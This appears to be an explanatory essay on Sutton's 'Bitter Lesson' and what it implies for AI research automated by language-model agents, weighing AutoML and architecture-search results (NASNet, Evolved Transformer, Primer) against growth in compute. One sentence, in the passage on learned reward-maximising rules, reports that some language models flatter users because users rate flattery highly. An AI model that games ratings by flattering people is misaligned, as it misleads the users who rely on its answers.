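# The Bitter Lesson and the Automation of AI Research by Language Models

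## What Sutton's essay says and the two arguments drawn from it

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on his website, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that in seventy years of artificial intelligence research, general methods that use growing computation had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The lesson is bitter for the researchers, many of whom had spent years on the losing methods.

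People now cite Sutton's essay in a dispute it does not address, over what would happen if language models took over AI research. The companies that build the strongest models are trying to make this happen. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, describes automating AI research as a public milestone for every leading laboratory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Some readers take the bitter lesson to mean that whatever such systems discover will matter little compared with the growth of computing power. Others take it to mean that the systems will displace human researchers, because the systems are themselves products of computing power.

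### The argument of the essay

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Most researchers, he says, work as though the amount of computation were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a system. For example, a programmer who wanted a better chess program on the same machine would do best to teach it more about chess. But far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

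Sutton grants that building in knowledge and exploiting computation need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice they do. Time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to benefit from more computation. Much of the argument depends on this last point, because otherwise hand-coded knowledge would be a head start that later computation adds to, and nobody would have to throw it away.

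He gives four cases:

- **Chess:** the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game.
- **Go:** the same thing happened twenty years later, when programs combined search at scale with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech:** in a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
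- **Vision:** neural networks that assume little beyond convolution (one small filter passed over the whole image) and a few invariances replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton sees a pattern in these examples. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but in the long run it plateaus and even holds progress back. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales computation through search and learning.

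Sutton thinks search and learning are the only two methods that seem to scale without limit. A program that searches generates candidates, such as possible chess moves, and checks which lead to the best results. A program that learns adjusts its internal numbers to fit data or experience. Both can always use more computation, since there are always more positions to examine or more examples to learn from. A hand-written rule, such as one saying that knights are weak at the edge of the board, does not improve with more computation.

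Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, complicates this history. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, calls it a hybrid in his notes on the essay. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second, but it also judged them by some 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. One feature, on the worth of a rook behind certain pawns, was critical in a game against Kasparov. AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules alone, without such features, so the long-run claim survives. But Nielsen objects that the word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

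Nielsen also doubts how widely the lesson applies. Algorithms based on human understanding have improved the factoring of large integers far more than faster hardware has. He thinks that dismissing this example because factoring isn't AI comes close to defining AI as whatever human understanding has trouble with. Anyone who applies the lesson to AI research therefore has to show that research is the kind of activity the lesson covers and that the long run is near enough to matter.

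### "By our methods" and "a means was found"

Two phrases in the essay matter more in the dispute over research agents than they did to its first readers. One comes near the end, where Sutton turns from history to advice. He writes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in their own simple pictures of space, objects or symmetries, and build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things. These methods must be able to find good approximations, he adds, but the search for them "should be by our methods, not by us".

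On a narrow reading, the methods search for content, such as how to judge a chess position, what an edge looks like, or which sounds make up a word. People still design the methods, and "our" refers to those people. On a wide reading, the advice also applies to learning methods themselves, which people have been designing by hand. Sutton's next sentence gives some support to the wide reading, because he says he wants AI agents "that can discover like we can", and people discover learning methods. But in none of his four cases did a program design a learning method. People devised the search or the learning, and the program applied it to a game, to sound or to images. The wide reading is an extension of the essay, perhaps a good one, and it needs support beyond the historical record that Sutton cites.

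The other phrase comes at the end of Sutton's account of speech recognition. He writes that researchers' attempts to make machines work the way they thought their own minds worked proved a colossal waste of time when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". The last clause matters because cheaper chips alone did not beat the experts on phonemes. Someone also had to find a statistical method that could use the extra computation to recognise words correctly. Sutton does not say who found the means, but in speech recognition it was people, who discovered the hidden Markov model (a statistical model of how one sound follows another).

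Sutton does not say how much of the credit for progress in AI belongs to computation and how much to the methods that use it. A reader who thinks a suitable method always turns up once hardware is cheap enough will give nearly all the credit to hardware. But if hardware can sit underused for years until somebody has the right idea, a machine that had such ideas sooner would be very valuable.

### Automated research and how to measure its results

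Researchers were trying to have programs design learning systems before today's language models existed. Automated machine learning (AutoML) covers programs that choose architectures, settings or training rules in place of a human expert. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Taking the Human out of Learning Applications* that the motive is to reduce the demand for experienced experts, because good results in machine learning take a lot of knowledge and labour.

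Neural architecture search (NAS) is the branch of AutoML that looks for the layout of a neural network, meaning its operations and how they connect. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, sort this work by its search space (the layouts the program may consider), its search strategy (how the program picks the next layout to try) and its way of estimating how well a layout will perform. The survey *AutoML* (2019) covers one design in which a neural network learns by reinforcement learning to find the best layouts for other networks. People still define the search space, and the program cannot find a layout outside it.

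A research agent is a language model that proposes changes, writes code, runs experiments and uses the results to choose its next step. *AIM* (2026) gives a similar description. Older AutoML picks from a fixed set of configurations, while a research agent can alter any part of the code, as *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) points out. The simplest version is a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the agent edits a training script, evaluates the result, and keeps or discards the change (*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, 2026).

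To weigh such an agent's discoveries against the growth of hardware, one needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, lays out the usual one. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A better method, whether a new algorithm or better data, lets a developer reach the same capability with less of it, and the factor saved is the efficiency gain. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

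effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a level of performance that used to take 3 × 10²⁴. The efficiency gain is 3, so a laboratory that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 3 × 10²⁵. By this measure, tripling efficiency has the same effect as tripling hardware.

The formula is simplest when the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, but Epoch AI also describes scale-dependent innovations, methods whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. Suppose a method saves a factor of 2 on a small model and a factor of 20 on a model a thousand times larger. The idea was complete when it was first tried on the small model, but most of its value came with the additional hardware. The extra factor of 10 could be credited to either the idea or the hardware, and much of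 the disagreement over what the bitter lesson implies for automated research is about which one to credit.

### One essay, two thoughts

In February 2026 an economist preparing to teach the bitter lesson assessed how well it had held up in a post for EconLog, Econlib's economics blog. The economist found much to confirm it, since AlphaZero in games, GPT-3 and its successors in language, and neural networks trained at scale in vision had all overtaken systems that relied on hand-built expertise. But the economist argued that scale would not be enough. Energy and data are limited, so further progress would need better algorithms, and developers already rely on people to rate models' answers as part of training. In the economist's view, human insight had moved from encoding intelligence directly to steering systems that learn at scale, and capital and labour remain complements even when the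 capital is graphics chips and the labour is designing loss functions, the measures of error that training reduces.

A reader, Brent Buckner, replied that a call for better general learning algorithms in no way refutes the lesson. He added that the frontier laboratories are working to automate AI research, so people may have much less to do with finding those algorithms than the economist supposed. He also wrote that scaling at the recent rate looks feasible through 2030, which may be enough to produce AI that performs at about the level of a human expert in any knowledge work that people can do remotely.

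Buckner draws two independent points from Sutton. His point about 2030 relies on hardware to drive progress, and his point about the laboratories relies on machines to come up with the clever ideas. The economist took up the automation point in a follow-up, Economist Writing Every Day's *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog*, and conceded that there would be less need for people if the commenter was right. The economist also asked whether "scaling" is still the right word for how AI systems improve if they find ways to make themselves more efficient and so need no more hardware.

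### The two arguments as premises

The thought that hardware will swamp whatever agents discover, here the case against, has three premises:

1. Growth in compute yields most of the progress in AI.
2. Particular discoveries yield little, or their gains fade as compute grows.
3. Research agents produce particular discoveries.

If all three hold, automating discovery adds little to progress. In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*, Pandey (2025) also criticizes the notion of endless algorithmic self-improvement, writing that it "forgets the Bitter Lesson".

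Even if compute accounted for most past progress, automating research could still speed up progress a lot. Suppose discoveries made up a third of past progress, under a human workforce of a few thousand. A workforce of a million agents might raise that contribution many times over, so the historical share would be a poor guide to what came next. The argument that automation would add little therefore needs the premise that discoveries yield little or fade. That premise is hard to settle by definition alone, because scale-dependent innovations gain value as compute grows.

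The case against rests on the premise that agents produce small improvements, such as better settings or neater layouts, that a bigger training run makes irrelevant. This premise is open to a different challenge, because an agent might instead find a new general method that turns more computation into more capability. In Sutton's terms, that method would be a means, and he counts finding one among the conditions of the successes he describes.

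The case for, on the other side, concludes that agents will displace human design of AI systems:

1. General methods that use compute displace human design in the long run.
2. AI research is still mostly human design.
3. Language-model agents are such a general method.

*The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, a newsletter essay from The Algorithmic Bridge, bluntly makes the step from 1 to the conclusion, arguing that there is "no reason why AI research should be granted an exemption". This is the wide reading of "by our methods, not by us", so the doubts about that reading apply here too. Sutton's four cases show general methods displacing human knowledge inside a system. The conclusion requires general methods to displace the people who build the systems, and cases like chess cannot provide evidence for that.

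The claim that AI research is still mostly human design depends on when it is made. It becomes weaker as laboratories automate more of their work, but this hardly weakens the case for automation, since its supporters predict that change. The claim that language-model agents are general methods is more contentious. The model in a research agent learned largely from text that people wrote, and it runs inside a harness, a hand-written program that controls when the model is called, what input it receives and which results are kept. The agent can be seen as a learning system that improves with computation, or as a large store of human discoveries with some human engineering added. Sutton himself has since expressed doubts about whether language models fit his lesson.

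The two arguments largely address different questions. The case against concerns what research produces and how much that is worth, while the case for concerns who does the research. Both conclusions would be true if agents wrote every training recipe in the industry while progress continued to track the supply of chips. They could also both be false, if agents remained assistants to human researchers but still made a few discoveries that mattered enormously. Agents could also replace human researchers without speeding up progress, so the case for supports a prediction of rapid self-improvement only with an added premise about speed. Whether that premise is true depends on the value of discoveries, which is the subject of the case against.

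The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. AutoML is the closest precedent for the claim that particular discoveries yield little, because its programs designed parts of learning systems before language models could, and we can see what became of those designs as models grew. Experiments that run the same method at several levels of compute can show whether its gain fades or grows. The case for automating AI research depends on whether research agents do better research with more computation, and on whether a model that learned from human writing is the kind of method Sutton had in mind. Both cases are also affected by the supply of experiment compute, the computation used to test ideas before the final training run. If that is the scarce input, a laboratory with a million automated researchers may have most of them waiting for machines.

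## Did automated machine learning lose to scale?

None of the networks that AutoML programs designed displaced the Transformer, the hand-designed layout from 2017 that underlies today's language models. Readers can check whether growth in compute made the programs' discoveries irrelevant, because the researchers published what the programs searched, how much compute they used and how much they gained.

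### Computation in place of expertise

Google presented AutoML as a way to use computation for network design, which had needed experts. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) explained that Google's engineers and scientists designed its models by hand, and that one image classifier had taken many years of careful experimentation. They described a program that proposes a network, trains it and uses the result to improve its next proposal, repeating this thousands of times. They hoped it would eventually let non-experts create networks for their own needs.

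Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, thought that only a few people with doctorates could currently design neural networks, and he hoped that hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to within three to five years. By mid-2018 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had gone further and suggested that a hundred times more computation could replace machine-learning expertise. The research also contributed to a product, Google Cloud AutoML, according to Synced's *AI Interview* (2018).

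Dean's formula resembles the bitter lesson, published a year later, with the designers of learning systems in place of the chess experts. AutoML is therefore an awkward precedent for the case against automating AI research, because its promoters were also betting on compute. If AutoML lost to scale, one way of using compute lost to another, and we need to know why.

### Image classifiers

The modern work began with Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). One network, the controller, generated strings of symbols that each described the layout of another network. Their program built each network, trained it, and measured its accuracy on images held back from training. That accuracy was the controller's reward, so the controller became more likely to generate strings like the ones that had scored well.

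For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose the height and width of the filters (the small pattern detectors that a network passes over an image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, the number of filters from four options, and which earlier layers would feed into that layer. Zoph and Le used 800 graphics chips (GPUs) at once to train 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images. DenseNet, a hand-designed network with a similar architecture, misclassified 3.74%, and an improved DenseNet misclassified 3.46%, though Zoph and Le object that the improved version used a trick their own network lacked.

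The researchers also improved the controller's design themselves, lowering its error rate from 4.47% by adding 40 filters to each layer. Accounts of how long the search ran differ by a factor of two. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) write in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* that it used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. White and colleagues (2023) write in *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* that it took two weeks.

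CIFAR-10 is small compared with ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers, which has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) explained in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* that running the same search directly on ImageNet would have taken many months, so they simplified the search. They fixed the overall layout by hand as a stack of repeated modules, or cells, and the controller designed only the cells. It built them from 13 operations that the researchers had picked because they were common in published networks.

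This search took 500 GPUs four days on CIFAR-10. The researchers then stacked more copies of the best cells to build NASNet, an ImageNet classifier. It classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published design. It matched the accuracy of SENet, an unpublished hand-designed network, but used 23.8 billion operations per image instead of 42.3 billion.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the same set of cells by simulated evolution. Their program kept a population of 100 networks. At each step it picked a good one from a random sample, made one random change to it, trained the result, and discarded the oldest network in the population. It trained 20,000 networks in about seven days on 450 GPUs. The best one, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% on ImageNet at a size similar to NASNet's.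 The researchers then enlarged it until they ran out of memory, and it reached 83.9%. The new search method gained about 0.1 points over NASNet, while enlarging the network gained 1.1. The training code may have differed from NASNet's, so the comparison isn't clean, but the proportions fit the case against automated machine learning very well.

Fixing the layout by hand removes most of the bad designs in advance, so a sophisticated search has less to do. Google Research's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) compares the approach to building a house, where a fixed large-scale structure rules out mistakes such as putting the wall above the roof. Zoph and colleagues tested the effect by drawing cells at random from the same set their trained controller searched, with the same amount of compute. The controller's best cell beat the best random cell by a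 little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10. They took this as a sign that they had constructed the set of candidates well, and called random search a difficult baseline to beat.

### The Evolved Transformer

Zoph and Le had also searched for a better language model. Language models at the time were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a memory after each word. The formula for the update is called the cell, and the standard cell was the LSTM, which people had designed in the 1990s. The controller built new cells from addition, multiplication and four simple functions that each transform a single number. It tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells.

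On the Penn Treebank, a small, standard collection of text, the best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. When Zoph and Le put the cell into Google's translation system without any tuning, translations improved by 0.5 BLEU, a gain they described as not huge. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

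The Transformer arrived within a year. It processes all the words of a text together using attention, an operation that lets each word draw on the other words most relevant to it. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) points out that every earlier architecture search for language had tried to improve recurrent networks, and that better alternatives now existed. The paper therefore tries to improve the Transformer.

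Their search covered 7.3 × 10¹¹⁵ layouts for a translation model. Like Real and colleagues, they used evolution, but started the population from copies of the Transformer. The main search ran on 270 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and produced 15,000 candidates. To save compute, the program trained each candidate briefly and continued only with those that scored above the average of earlier ones. Over 13,000 candidates failed this first check.

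The researchers compared the winner, the Evolved Transformer, with the original at five sizes on English-to-German translation:

| Parameters in the original (millions) | Cost of original (trillion operations) | Cost of evolved version (trillion operations) | BLEU of original | BLEU of evolved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| 45.8 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
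| 61.1 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| 124.8 | 2.39 | 2.23 | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| 210.4 | 4.04 | 3.70 | 28.8 | 29.0 |

The evolved version's advantage in BLEU shrinks from 0.7 for the smallest model to 0.2 for the largest, but its advantage in efficiency does not shrink. It matches the original's 27.7 with 0.85 trillion operations instead of 1.19, a factor of 1.4, and beats the original's 28.8 with 2.23 trillion instead of 4.04, a factor of 1.8. So and colleagues suggest that overfitting (learning the training examples too specifically) may explain the shrinking BLEU advantage. When scores are close to the best a task allows, large reductions in compute correspond to tiny improvements in score, so a reader who compares only scores could conclude that more compute erases the advantage.

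Later work got similar results without the Evolved Transformer's expensive search. That search cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), whose own search cost about $1,250 on eight GPUs and gave slightly better results in three runs out of four. The cheaper search avoided training many candidates from scratch, as the earlier one had done. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.7 BLEU for a model trained for three days on eight GPUs and lists 29.8 for the Evolved Transformer. When some of the same Google researchers searched for a better language model in 2021, they started again from the original Transformer.

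### Primer

The strongest result in this line of work came from *Primer* (So et al., 2021), which used a program to rewrite the Transformer's code in terms of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but the program could build it from them. Earlier searches this open-ended, such as AutoML-Zero (2020), which tried to evolve machine-learning algorithms from scratch, had used only very small tasks.

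The search also had a different objective, ranking candidates by how well they predicted text after a fixed training budget equivalent to 24 hours on one TPU. A change that doubled the time per training step but tripled what the model learned from each step would therefore raise a candidate's rank. The researchers stopped poor candidates early, which cut the average training time to about 1.1 TPU-hours. For about 25,000 candidates, that comes to about 27,500 TPU-hours, less than the 71,800 hours on newer chips that they later used to train a single model to test the result.

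Two simple changes gave most of the benefit. One squared the output of the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The other added a small convolution inside attention to mix information from neighbouring words.

How much compute Primer saves depends on the model it is compared with. Against T5, a Google language model from 2019, it reached the same quality with 4.2 times less compute, at about 500 million parameters. But So and colleagues also tested a Transformer with several improvements that people had made since the original. To reach T5's quality, the original Transformer took about 15,700 TPU-hours, the human-improved version 4,600, and Primer 3,800. Human researchers had therefore already reduced the compute by a factor of about 3.4, and the machine-designed Primer reduced it by a further factor of 1.2. At a higher level of quality,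 Primer's advantage over the human-improved version grew to a factor of 2.

The researchers' main claim is that Primer's savings grow with compute, and this is true in two senses that matter differently here. Suppose a developer chooses the best model size for each budget. The loss *l*, a measure of prediction error, then falls with training compute *c* along a power law:

*l* = *a* × *c*^(−*k*)

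where *a* and *k* are constants that come from fitting the data. The researchers found that the lines for Primer and the Transformer were roughly parallel on a logarithmic plot, which means that Primer needs the same fraction of the Transformer's compute, 1/*b*, at every level of quality. The compute it saves is

*s* = *c* − *c*/*b* = *c* × (1 − 1/*b*)

If *b* is 2, a developer saves 50 hours on a budget of 100, or 500,000 on a budget of a million. The hours saved grow in proportion to the budget, but the efficiency gain stays at 2. The gain doesn't shrink with scale, as the case against automated machine learning requires, and it isn't a scale-dependent innovation either.

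The factor grows only when the model's size stays fixed and training goes on for longer. Both models then approach a limit, and the weaker one needs more and more extra training for each further improvement. The researchers warn that anyone can therefore inflate the savings by overtraining the baseline, so they copied T5's published training recipe exactly. Their largest test, at 1.9 billion parameters, gave a factor of 3 against a Transformer similar to a small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They concede that the full GPT-3 was orders of magnitude bigger.

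### What beat the searches

One explanation for AutoML's disappointing record is that larger models made its gains irrelevant. AmoebaNet fits this explanation, since enlarging the network improved accuracy much more than searching again did. But the efficiency gains of the Evolved Transformer and Primer held up or grew as models got larger, within the range the researchers tested. That range ends far below the size of current models, so it is uncertain whether the gains continue there.

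A weaker and more plausible version of this explanation is that the gains survived but were small compared with the growth in compute. A factor of 2 is equivalent to one doubling of hardware, and the largest models of 2020 had several hundred times the parameters of anything in the table above. But human research also looks small by this comparison. The human improvements to the Transformer that Primer was compared with were also worth a factor of about 3, and few people conclude from this that human research is not worth doing.

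Another explanation is that the hand-designed Transformer was already a better use of compute than any design the programs were searching. The history of the recurrent cell strongly supports this. Zoph and Le's program improved a kind of network that researchers were about to abandon, and the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widened as compute grew. The controller could not have produced a Transformer, because the cell had access only to the current word and the memory, and attention was not among the functions it could use.

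On this account, AutoML lost to the Transformer, a human discovery that compute alone did not produce from recurrent networks. Sutton describes this sort of discovery as a means of putting massive computation to good use. AutoML's loss is therefore weaker evidence that discoveries matter little.

A third possibility is that the searches were too narrow and the search method did not improve as compute grew. The searches were narrow because they chose filters from a menu and used layouts fixed in advance. The second claim needs more explanation, because Sutton names search as one of the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and architecture search is a form of search.

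A chess program does a fixed amount of work on each position, so a computer ten times faster can examine ten times as many, but an architecture search has to train each network it examines. If compute grows tenfold and developers respond by training models that take ten times as much compute, the same share of their compute covers the same number of trials, and the search is no better than before. Zoph lists this problem in later slides, saying that architecture search needs about 10,000 training trials even on a carefully designed set of candidates, and is not applicable when a single trial is computationally heavy.

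The usual remedy is to evaluate candidates with less compute and hope that the results transfer to the full task. This worked for architectures found on CIFAR-10 and then used on ImageNet, and Primer's designers found that seven hours of training was nearly as informative as 24. So and colleagues, however, tried training on only part of the translation data and several forms of early stopping, and none predicted performance on the full task well enough. They had to use hurdles instead, and still trained the promising candidates for a long time.

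The programs also learned very little. Zoph and Le's controller for image classifiers was a network with two layers of 35 units, and it started each search with no knowledge of machine learning. After 12,800 trials it had learned something about which filters work well together, but this did not help it find a better recurrent cell. A larger budget gave it more trials but did not teach it to search well with only a few. Dean seems to have seen the need for something better. In the abstract of his keynote to a 2019 workshop, *An Overview of Google's Work on AutoML and Future Directions*, he looks ahead to systems that use massively multi-task learning to solve new problems automatically.

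One experiment helps separate these explanations. Before their main run, So and colleagues compared two versions of the same evolutionary search, running each three times with equal compute. One version started from copies of the Transformer and the other from random layouts. The best models from the Transformer start had an average perplexity of 4.50, compared with 4.75 for the plain Transformer and 5.23 for the best models from the random start. The search could improve a good human design somewhat, but it did not match that design when it started from random layouts.

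The search that produced Primer ran into the same difficulty with a less restricted set of candidates. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The researchers concluded from small trial runs that searching was infeasible without a strong starting point, so they too began from the Transformer.

So and colleagues kept model size the same throughout their comparison, so growing scale cannot explain why the random start failed. The result fits a search that was too weak to reach the designs that mattered, and a human idea that happened to be very good. These explanations are connected, because the Transformer had to come from people when the search was too weak to find it. The comparison does not show whether a better search would have succeeded. That matters for research agents, because a program that reads the literature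 and chooses its experiments with some understanding would have knowledge the controller lacked, although each trial would still take increasing amounts of compute.

### A learning rule found by machine

Researchers later also automated the design of optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. A search over short programs produced Lion (2023). VeLO (2022) is an optimizer that is itself a neural network. Google researchers trained it for about 4,000 TPU-months, and others have since questioned whether the result justified that much compute.

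The best evidence that machine-designed methods can benefit from growing compute comes from reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field. In 2025 Oh and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their system had discovered a reinforcement-learning rule that beat several human-designed ones. Such a rule tells an agent how to change its behaviour based on its observations and rewards, such as changes in a video game's score.

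At the lower level of the system, a population of agents, each a neural network, learns to play Atari games. At the upper level, another network, the meta-network, serves as the learning rule that the agents follow. The system measures how well the agents learn, estimates how a small change in the rule would have affected their learning, and changes the meta-network accordingly. Then the agents learn under the new rule, and the process repeats.

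This work differs from the architecture searches in two ways. First, the rule improved as the researchers gave the system more compute and more distinct environments to learn from. Sutton favors methods that improve in this way, and the controllers of 2016 and 2017 could not. Second, the rule outperformed several human-designed rules on tasks that were not used to discover it. An efficient cell for image classifiers is useful mainly for classifying images, but a better learning rule could improve many different systems, including the ones that use the most compute. The rule is therefore hard to dismiss as the kind of specific discovery that a bigger training run makes irrelevant.

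People still did a good deal of the work. The main conceptual advance was a new way for a network to express a learning rule, which determined the set of rules the system could consider. That set had to be broad enough to include rules people hadn't thought of, and smooth enough for a program to search in small steps. A radically different idea of what reinforcement learning is would lie outside the set, and extending it would take further human insight. As with NASNet, people defined the search space and a machine searched within it, but here the space was broad enough for extra compute to improve the results.

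The system also relied on being given a reward. An Atari game comes with a score, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to write a reward that can't be earned in some unwanted way. For example, some language models flatter their users because users rate flattery highly. A better rule for maximising rewards doesn't fix this problem and might make it worse.

The system found its rule through a long series of small improvements, each building on the last. Such hill-climbing can work well when small changes keep leading to better rules, but it does not compare unrelated ideas or abandon one approach for another, as a community of researchers does. A language model that can write code might explore learning rules more as researchers do.

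## How a discovery's value changes as compute grows

Most of the efficiency gains that AutoML programs found were between about 1.2x and 4x. Developers have increased the compute in their largest training runs several-fold each year, so a gain of that size might seem to matter for only a few months.

### How soon compute matches a gain

Suppose a laboratory finds a method with an efficiency gain of *g*, while training compute grows by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, growth alone has multiplied compute by *r*^*t*. It matches the gain when *r*^*t* = *g*, so

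*t* = ln *g* / ln *r*

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch AI's figure of 4.2 times a year for the growth of the largest training runs. Epoch's estimates range from 4 to 5, and the table uses 5 because faster growth favors the case against automated research. The table also gives the times for a growth rate of 2, because growth may slow. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), limits on investment or chip factories might slow it by around 2029.

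| Efficiency gain | Time to match it if compute grows 5× a year | Time to match it if compute grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 24 days | 55 days |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 1 year |
| 26 | 2 years | 4.7 years |

Karpathy reported a gain of about a factor of 1.11 from his research loop. The Transformer, one of the best ideas in the field, led the LSTM by a factor of 26 at one point in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. At current growth rates, hardware matches Karpathy's gain in less than a month and the Transformer's in two years.

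But extra compute that matches a method's gain doesn't cancel it, because a laboratory that keeps the method keeps the multiplier however much hardware it adds. Suppose two laboratories have the same compute, growing fivefold a year, and only one has a method with a constant gain of 1.5. By the formula, that laboratory is three months ahead today and will still be three months ahead in ten years, unless its rival copies the method. A single discovery can't produce sustained growth, which requires one discovery after another, so the case against depends on how fast discoveries arrive.

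### Software progress beside hardware growth

If better methods raise efficiency by a factor of *s* each year, effective compute grows by *s* × *r*. The logarithms of the two factors add, so the share of growth that comes from better methods is

ln *s* / (ln *s* + ln *r*)

If better methods multiply effective compute by 3 each year and physical compute grows 5 times a year, effective compute grows 15 times a year, and better methods account for 41% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If better methods instead multiply it by 10 each year, with the same growth in physical compute, they account for 59%.

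Small gains can produce numbers like these if they arrive often and compound. Ten or eleven gains of 1.11x in a year multiply to about 3x. A research system that found a new 1.11x gain every 24 days would contribute as much as the hardware does.

The speed of software progress is very uncertain. In an Epoch AI post, Anson Ho collected estimates, mostly for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The central estimates run from 3 to about 20 times a year, and the error bars from about 1.1 to 300. His own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If compute grows 5 times a year, that range means better methods account for 30% to 71% of progress. So we can't tell from this evidence whether hardware or software has mattered more. The evidence does count against the claim that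 software has contributed almost nothing, since its share is nearly a third even at the low end of Ho's range.

The estimates are wide partly because of how researchers make them. One approach measures how much less compute newer models need to reach a given level of capability. This can go badly wrong with few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply progress by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, a year. Another approach fits a statistical model to data on many systems. Ho had used this approach, assuming that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption could bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

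Ho still thinks that "several times per year" is about right, because different approaches and individual comparisons agree on it. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3 from 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The difference implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. He also points out that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if hardware accounts for nearly all progress.

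### Better algorithms or better data

Ho doubts that new algorithms can account for all this progress. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs are fairly similar.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress consists of improvements in training data. Laboratories used to train on raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, mix sources deliberately, and add text written by other models. Companies that supply training data have also grown, and one of them, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

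Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to software comes from hardware, as the case against would predict. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with only 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, which makes this an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But the small model could not have learned with so little compute if the large one had not already been trained.

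Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, separated the effects of data and algorithms more directly. The researchers took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The collections ranged from a small set of web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered. The researchers trained small models on combinations of recipe and collection, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

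At the largest budget, improvements in data raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and improvements in the recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together they raised it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is less than the 44 that multiplying the two separate gains would give. The researchers give several reasons why their annual rate is lower than other estimates, including that the models were small and some improvements help only large models.

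They also warn against concluding that work on the recipes was unimportant. Larger training runs can fail in many ways: numbers inside the network explode or vanish, memory runs out, or the run becomes too slow to finish. Much research on models has removed such obstacles, and a measure based on reaching the same score with less compute does not count this contribution. In Sutton's terms, these researchers were finding ways to use massive computation.

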